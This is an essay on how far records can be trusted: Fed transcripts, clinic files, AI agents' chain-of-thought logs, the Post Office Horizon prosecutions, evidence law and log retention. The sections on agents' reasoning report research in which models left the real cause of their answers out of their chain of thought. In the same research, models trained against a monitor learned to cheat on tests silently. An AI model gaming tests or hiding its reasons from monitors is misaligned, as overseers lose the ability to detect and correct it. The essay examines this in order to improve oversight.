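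Members may also have kept arguing in private. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Nobody published a transcript of those talks. Private talks probably don't explain the newcomer effects, which got stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors and looked only at the presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately. Still, someone who reads only the transcripts can't tell whether a committee has stopped arguing or now argues in private.

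### Files written for a suspicious reader

Unlike the committee's members, who changed their words when they learned of a new audience, staff who write files for a living usually have their audience in mind from the start. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a 1967 chapter, the American sociologist Garfinkel (2000) describes how he tried to use a Los Angeles psychiatric clinic's files to learn how it chose patients for treatment. Much of the information he wanted was missing. He required the people extracting it to have graduate training in sociology, told them to search hard, and let them draw inferences.

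Garfinkel argued that the clinic's staff had good reasons to keep files that were bad for research. Recording a fact takes time, and nobody at the clinic knew which facts a future researcher would want. Staff also knew that a file might one day be used to judge them, so they wrote it to show, if anyone asked, that they had dealt with the patient properly. He compared this to the record of a contract, in which each side keeps what it would need in a dispute. The entries were often brief and vague, because colleagues who knew the clinic could fill in the rest.

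A checker should therefore ask who the writer expected to read an entry and what that reader could do to the writer. An entry that makes its writer look bad, such as Millikan's notes on the drops he rejected, is stronger evidence than one that shows the writer following procedure. A gap may mean nothing happened, or that something happened and nobody saw any benefit in recording it. A reader who infers what is missing, as Garfinkel allowed his assistants to do, may fill the gap with what she already expected to find.

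His study covered one clinic, and he didn't measure how often staff slanted entries to protect themselves. Staff are probably most tempted to do this in records that nobody uses for the work itself. In an intensive care ward, by contrast, staff need an accurate note of the last dose of a drug, because a colleague will act on it within hours.

### What an agent did and why it did it

An AI agent's log records both events and the model's stated reasons. The events are tool calls and their results. If the log shows that the model asked to delete a file and the software reported success, a checker can compare this with the file store. The stated reasons are in the chain of thought, where the model might write that the file was a duplicate. Even if the log preserves that sentence perfectly, it doesn't show that this was why the model deleted the file.

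Courts reject reasons that an agency invents after its decision. A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so this rule would not exclude it, but the reasons in it can still be false. The official reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census, for example, was false from the start.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, so an honest account of its reasons would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, with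 elaborate arguments for the hinted answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These hints were very easy to use, so the results may overstate the problem for serious misbehaviour. A model can copy "the answer is A" without writing any working, but planning a complicated theft that way would be harder. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behaviour, which required several steps of working, the models revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning. The models could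 learn to hide it, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

All these models are now old. OpenAI has since said that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, fell in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. This may be because a more capable model can do harder tasks without writing out the steps. If so, the protection that Emmons and colleagues described will cover fewer tasks as models improve.

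### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the high-scoring attempts, including its chain of thought.

Suppose a model has to fix some software, and the grader gives one point if the software passes its tests. The model finds that it can also earn the point by tampering with the tests. The developer notices the model writing "I'll just change the test" and sets the grader to deduct a point whenever the model writes such a sentence.

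An attempt that cheats and admits it now scores 1 − 1 = 0, while one that cheats without admitting it still scores 1. An honest fix also scores 1, but if the task is hard, the model may rarely produce one. The developer wanted to punish cheating, but the penalty applies only when the model admits it, so the training favours silent cheating.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions and answers. But when the researchers penalized the other model in training for cheating that the monitor flagged, that model eventually learned to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought and still cheated at a substantial rate.

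OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders aren't given the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. They therefore can't penalise admissions that appear there, so training puts less pressure on the model to leave them out.

Drori, Marks and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that a model can learn to hide its reasons even when the grader sees only its final answers. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answers, so a habit of making answers look innocent can spread to the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning can also make an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer reinforces the reasoning too. If OpenAI kept to its policy throughout Astra's training, the policy wasn't enough to prevent the fall in monitorability.

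### Four remedies compared

The Fed's five-year delay kept its discussions from moving the markets, but newcomers still changed how they spoke, presumably because their careers would last longer than five years. A longer delay might help, but it would also hide mistakes for longer. For AI models, delay matters much less than whether anyone uses the record in training. A company could publish a model's chain of thought the same day without putting pressure on the model, as long as reactions to it didn't affect what the model was rewarded for.

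Keeping acts and reasons in separate records limits the damage if the reasons become unreliable. A machine that an AI agent doesn't control can log the agent's tool calls, whatever the agent writes in its chain of thought. But a record of acts alone can miss most of the disagreement behind a decision. Iaryczower and colleagues report that 22% of the recommendations Fed members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, while only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

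The third remedy is to keep the record of reasons away from whoever hands out rewards, as OpenAI says it does and as aviation law partly does with cockpit recordings. This is inexpensive but takes restraint, because a developer who reads that a model plans to cheat will want to train the plan away. She should instead fix the test that rewarded cheating. She can also recreate the same pressure without noticing, for instance by training five versions of a model and releasing the one with the cleanest-looking chains of thought.

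None of these shows whether a particular reason was the real one. To test that, a checker can re-run the agent with one input changed, as in the case of the deleted database, which she couldn't do with a committee. Suppose an agent refuses a refund and writes that the customer missed the 30-day deadline. If it refuses almost as often when the date is changed to meet the deadline, something else was enough to produce a refusal, and she can then try changing the customer's name or country.

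Changing the inputs is the best of the four for a disputed decision, because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But if the customer was late and had also broken the chair herself, either fact could be enough for a refusal, and changing only the date would make a true reason look false. The checker also needs access to the model and has to think of the right input to change. A chain of thought can suggest one, even if the checker doesn't believe it.

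### Keeping an imperfect record of reasons

A record that leaves out the real reason in most of the cases tested can still be useful, because an admission is more informative than a silence. Suppose that agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs and admit it in 25% of those, about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints, and that a reader wrongly sees an admission in 1% of the 900 honest runs. She will flag 25 runs correctly and 9 wrongly, so about three-quarters of her flags will be right, compared with one in ten if she picked runs at random.

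Of the 966 runs she doesn't flag, 75 (about 8%) involve cheating, so the lack of a flag has hardly changed the odds. Companies can gain a lot by reading chains of thought to find problems, but they claim far too much if they cite clean ones as proof of good behaviour.

Repeated runs improve the odds of catching a habit. If a model cheats the same way in ten runs, and each run independently has a 25% chance of including an admission, the chance of at least one admission is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The calculation no longer holds if training has taught the model to hide its reasons, because it may then admit nothing in any run.

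The strongest objection to keeping such records is that fluent false reasons can mislead a reader who would otherwise examine the acts more carefully. METR's automated readers came to share the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Checkers can reduce this risk by having one reader examine the tool calls and results before another sees the chain of thought, then looking closely at runs where the two disagree. Deleting the reasons would remove the risk, but then nobody could see whether models were becoming less open about them. Economists can measure how publicity changed the Fed's debates only because the staff kept the transcripts from the years when members thought nobody would read them.

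## Who may see the record and who must prove it reliable

The technology company Fujitsu kept a detailed record of what staff typed into the computers in Britain's post offices. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over money that the computers showed as missing, often without checking that record, and the courts presumed that the computers worked. A record is little help to accused people who can't see it, especially if they must also prove that the computer went wrong.

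### The Horizon prosecutions

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office, usually inside small shops. Around 2000 the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon. Every four or five weeks a sub-postmaster counted her cash and stock and compared them with the amounts Horizon calculated from the branch's transactions. If she had less than the calculated amounts, the Post Office normally made her pay the difference.

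Jo Hamilton ran the shop and post office in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. The Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024).

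Hamilton and 41 others appealed, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). In those 39 cases, the Post Office had treated Horizon's figure as a real loss without proving that any money was missing, and had withheld what it knew about the system's faults. The judges said it had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Defendants had to show that Horizon was wrong, while the Post Office held the evidence they needed. The judges found that the other three prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's reliability.

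Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's report in July 2025. He found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The volume mostly covers compensation and the harm to victims, including a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of the scandal. The final report, which may assign blame, had not been published by the end of November 2026, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

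### What the audit data could have shown

More than 500 sub-postmasters also sued the Post Office. The judge, Peter Fraser, explained in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that Fujitsu kept "audit data" from every branch, including the keys that staff pressed, in storage that was supposed to be impossible to overwrite. For everyday queries the Post Office used a separate management database, Credence, which didn't record every keystroke, although the Post Office's own witnesses disagreed about whether it did.

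In October 2012 a customer in Lepton, Yorkshire, paid a £76.09 phone bill by withdrawing £80 from a bank account and taking £3.91 in change. According to Credence, the sub-postmaster then reversed the bill payment, which would have left him holding £76.09 of the Post Office's money. The Post Office charged him that sum and he paid it, but he denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer who checked the audit data found that Horizon had made the reversal itself while recovering from a fault.

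Helen Rose, the Post Office employee who wrote up the case, warned that people could misread the same data in prosecutions. Few sub-postmasters would have paid an accountant to dispute £76, and the Post Office would have kept the money if no accountant had been involved.

The audit data wouldn't have settled every case. If a bug made Horizon write a false entry, write-once storage would preserve it. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, without telling the sub-postmaster. To investigate a shortfall properly, a checker would also have needed Fujitsu's list of known faults and a reliable log of what its staff had changed.

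The fault records were frank. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote of one bug that it had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser considered such entries a good way of getting at the truth, because the people writing them weren't defending Horizon to anyone. But Fujitsu disclosed some 5,000 of these records only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended, and Fraser concluded without them that the original Horizon was not robust.

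### Why the logs didn't help the defendants

Fujitsu's contract covered a set number of requests for audit data each year, and the Post Office paid for any more, apparently hundreds of pounds each. Fraser cited internal documents suggesting that the cost deterred staff from requesting data in some cases. The Post Office also argued that it couldn't sensibly "crack open" a sealed store for every small correction, though reading a store that nobody can overwrite doesn't damage it. Fraser agreed that routine corrections didn't justify retrieving the data, but saw no good reason to avoid it when someone's job or liberty was at stake.

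Sub-postmasters were in a worse position. Many didn't know that the audit data existed, and some would have needed an expert to understand it. Neither company generally told them about known bugs, so they didn't know about one another's problems, and a defendant could easily believe that hers was the only branch affected.

The Post Office's barrister suggested at the trial that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon fault. Fraser rejected the comparison, but even a very low error rate would have been little comfort. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches closed their accounts 12 times a year and Horizon created a false shortfall in one account out of 5,000. Then

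12,000 × 12 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 29 false shortfalls a year

Horizon would have been right 99.98% of the time. But the Post Office was prosecuting only about 50 people a year, so false shortfalls on that scale could have accounted for more than half of those prosecutions. Because theft is rare too, Horizon's accuracy across all accounts is a poor guide to its accuracy in the few that end up in court.

### The presumption that computers work

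English law once required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly (section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984). The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that the test was too hard to meet for large networks, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data.

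Parliament repealed section 69 through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to that repeal. Nothing replaced the section, so courts relied on an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The change took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

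*The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes the presumption as rebuttable. But a defendant usually needs the other side's records to rebut it. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers asked several times for more of its data. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Hers was one of the 39 convictions that the judges later quashed.

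In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on changing the rule, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed no outcome, so the presumption still seems to have been in force then, several years after the scandal.

Restoring section 69 would probably not be enough. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, and Fujitsu's staff were willing to vouch for Horizon. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, from a group of academics, calls both the old section and the presumption outdated, partly because police now use AI systems that output only probabilities.

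A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Mason, proposed a better approach in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known faults, its security audits and the records of who could change its data. If these raised real doubts, that party would have to prove the disputed output reliable. A well-run organisation should already have these documents, so disclosure needn't cost much. Some defendants would use them to raise hopeless objections to breath tests and phone bills. That is a reason to apply the rule only where the case depends heavily on the computer's own calculations.

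Software may soon also affect which records defendants receive. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced in July 2026 that police would use AI to sort and summarise evidence, since an average fraud case now involves over 4 million documents. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that prosecutors may not know how their supplier's system classifies a document as irrelevant. If such a system had treated Fujitsu's fault records as routine maintenance notes, the defence might never have learned of them. Police should log what they asked the system to find and what it rejected, so that someone can check a sample.

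### American evidence rules

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Business records are an exception under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A company can use a record if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event and making such records was a regular part of its business. An employee can confirm this in a written certificate.

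In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave his railway company a statement two days after an accident and died before the trial. The Supreme Court refused to accept the statement as a business record because its main use was in lawsuits, not in running trains. A log that an AI company generates automatically fits the business-records exception much more easily than a report it writes after an incident.

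The exception still resembles the English presumption in that, once the company has met the basic conditions, its opponent has to show that the record is untrustworthy.

If a machine made the entry without a person's input, many courts don't treat it as hearsay and instead ask whether the system produces accurate results. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing under Rule 902(13). Rule 902(14) lets an expert certify a copy of electronic data by its hash. If the copy's hash matches that of the original phone or server, the party doesn't have to bring a technician to court to prove that they are the same. This saves time in ordinary cases, but a perfect, certified copy of the Lepton data in Credence would still have been wrong about who was responsible.

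Proposed Rule 707 covers machines that do an expert's work, such as software that judges whether two voices match. A party offering such a machine's output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the test for expert testimony, that is, that it rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

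A committee of the federal courts published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. It isn't in force and, under the timetable for new rules, couldn't apply before December 2027. The Justice Department opposed it, and some critics fear that it would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert the other side could question.

Rule 707 might not have covered Horizon, since adding up a branch's takings isn't obviously expert work. For AI agents, the rule would probably apply to a model's opinion that a customer's document was forged, but not to the log entry showing that the model rejected the document. Someone would still have to show separately that the log was accurate.

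### Logs as a paid extra

In 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June because its staff had written an alert that searched a log showing each time someone opened a message. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with its premium licence. The same hackers could have read email at an agency with a cheaper licence, and the agency would have had no record of what they read.

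Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give ordinary customers more detailed logs at no extra charge and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, said in its April 2024 review of the intrusion that cloud companies should include such logs in their basic service. This is reasonable, because the supplier creates the risk by running the system and the customer can't record the events herself. Suppliers will presumably raise prices to cover the cost of storage, but every customer will already have the logs when she discovers that she needs them.

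Microsoft's own records were incomplete too. The company could not establish how the hackers had obtained a secret signing key, partly because it no longer had logs from the time when they might have taken it.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

Keeping every record and opening it to everyone would solve these problems, but it would expose the private lives of the people in the logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. To show how often this happened, the Times needed to see what ChatGPT had told its users.

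OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York overseeing a lawsuit against the company, ordered it to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete. One concern was that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete those conversations. The order also covered users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, including people who had asked ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce, but it excluded customers on OpenAI's enterprise plan.

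The general duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving conversations from certain accounts the newspapers identified.

The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only what seemed relevant, saying that more than 99.99% of it had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order.

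Sample size matters when the behaviour is rare. If ChatGPT reproduced a long passage in one conversation out of 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 examples, whereas a sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none. The apparently irrelevant conversations are also useful, because calculating how common copying is requires knowing how many conversations had none. And if OpenAI had chosen the relevant ones, the Times would have had to trust its opponent's search. These are good reasons for the second order, but weaker ones for the first, which kept an enormous number of conversations that nobody was likely to read.

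### Deletion and delayed discovery

Deleting logs quickly protects people from leaks, nosy employees and lawsuits between strangers. But it also favours a company whose mistakes take time to surface. Suppose half the people an AI system harms find out within six months, and half of those still unaware find out in each six months after that. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, only about 11% of those people will find out while the logs still exist. Keeping the logs for six months raises this to 50%, and keeping them for two years raises it to 94%.

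The delays are often long. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average time to discover a data breach at 181 days. That is about as long as European law will generally require companies to keep logs of high-risk AI, which is six months. Hamilton waited more than 13 years between her guilty plea and her successful appeal.

How long a company keeps a log should therefore depend on what the log records. If an agent refused a loan or deleted a file, the company should keep the record for years, but it could delete a chat about holiday plans within weeks. It should also stop deleting related records as soon as somebody complains. In Europe, people have a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim. That exception doesn't help a person whose log was deleted before she knew she had a claim.

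### Compromises and what they cost

The ChatGPT sample was a common compromise, in which outsiders receive part of the record with names removed. Removing names may not hide who people are. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, identified only by number. Reporters soon traced number 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people with her surname. Heavier redaction lowers that risk but can remove details a checker needs, such as which customers an AI system turned down. A random sample is also nearly useless to someone who wants the log of her own case.

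Outsiders can instead read the full record on the keeper's premises, so no copy leaves. Lawyers for the Times searched OpenAI's training data this way, on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to redo a lot of work. OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had requested. Whoever was right, outsiders who work on the keeper's equipment depend on the keeper, as METR's investigators did when they studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

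A neutral custodian avoids that dependence. Since 2014, the drug company Johnson & Johnson has let a group at Yale University decide which researchers may analyse data from its clinical trials. A similar body could hold the logs of AI agents and release them under fixed rules, much as accident investigators control cockpit recordings. Somebody would have to pay the custodian, and a single store of logs from many companies would attract hackers. The custodian would also have to be truly neutral. Fujitsu was a separate company from the Post Office, but it had built Horizon, earned a lot of money from it and would have suffered if courts had learned how often the system failed.

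Keeping only hashes protects privacy best but preserves the least information. A hash made on the day a customer talked with a company's agent can prove that her saved copy of the conversation is genuine, but it can't recover the text if nobody saved it. Hashes of short entries can also reveal their contents. Someone who knows that an entry reads either "approved" or "refused" can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, but anyone who wants to prove a match later will need that number as well as the text.

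A company can also encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the entries should no longer be readable. It computes the log's hashes from the encrypted text, so the chain still passes its checks afterwards. The company can then honour a request for erasure without breaking a record it has promised not to alter. But it can also use this method to destroy evidence against itself instantly, without leaving a gap in the log, and it can't prove to a customer that no copy of the key remains.

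Splitting the key among several parties makes abuse harder. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random number, say 3, and computes three shares:

7 + 3 = 10

7 + (2 × 3) = 13

7 + (3 × 3) = 16

The company gets the first share, a regulator the second and a customers' group the third. Any two of them can recover the key. For instance, the company and the regulator see that their shares differ by 3, then subtract 3 from the company's share of 10 to get the key, 7. Alone, the company can't tell whether the key is 7 and the random number is 3, or the key is 2 and the random number is 8. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

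No single party can then read the entries or make them unreadable by destroying its share, but any two can do either if they agree. The entries also become permanently unreadable if two of the three parties lose their shares through carelessness. The software that creates the key has to discard it after handing out the shares, so it should run somewhere the company doesn't control.
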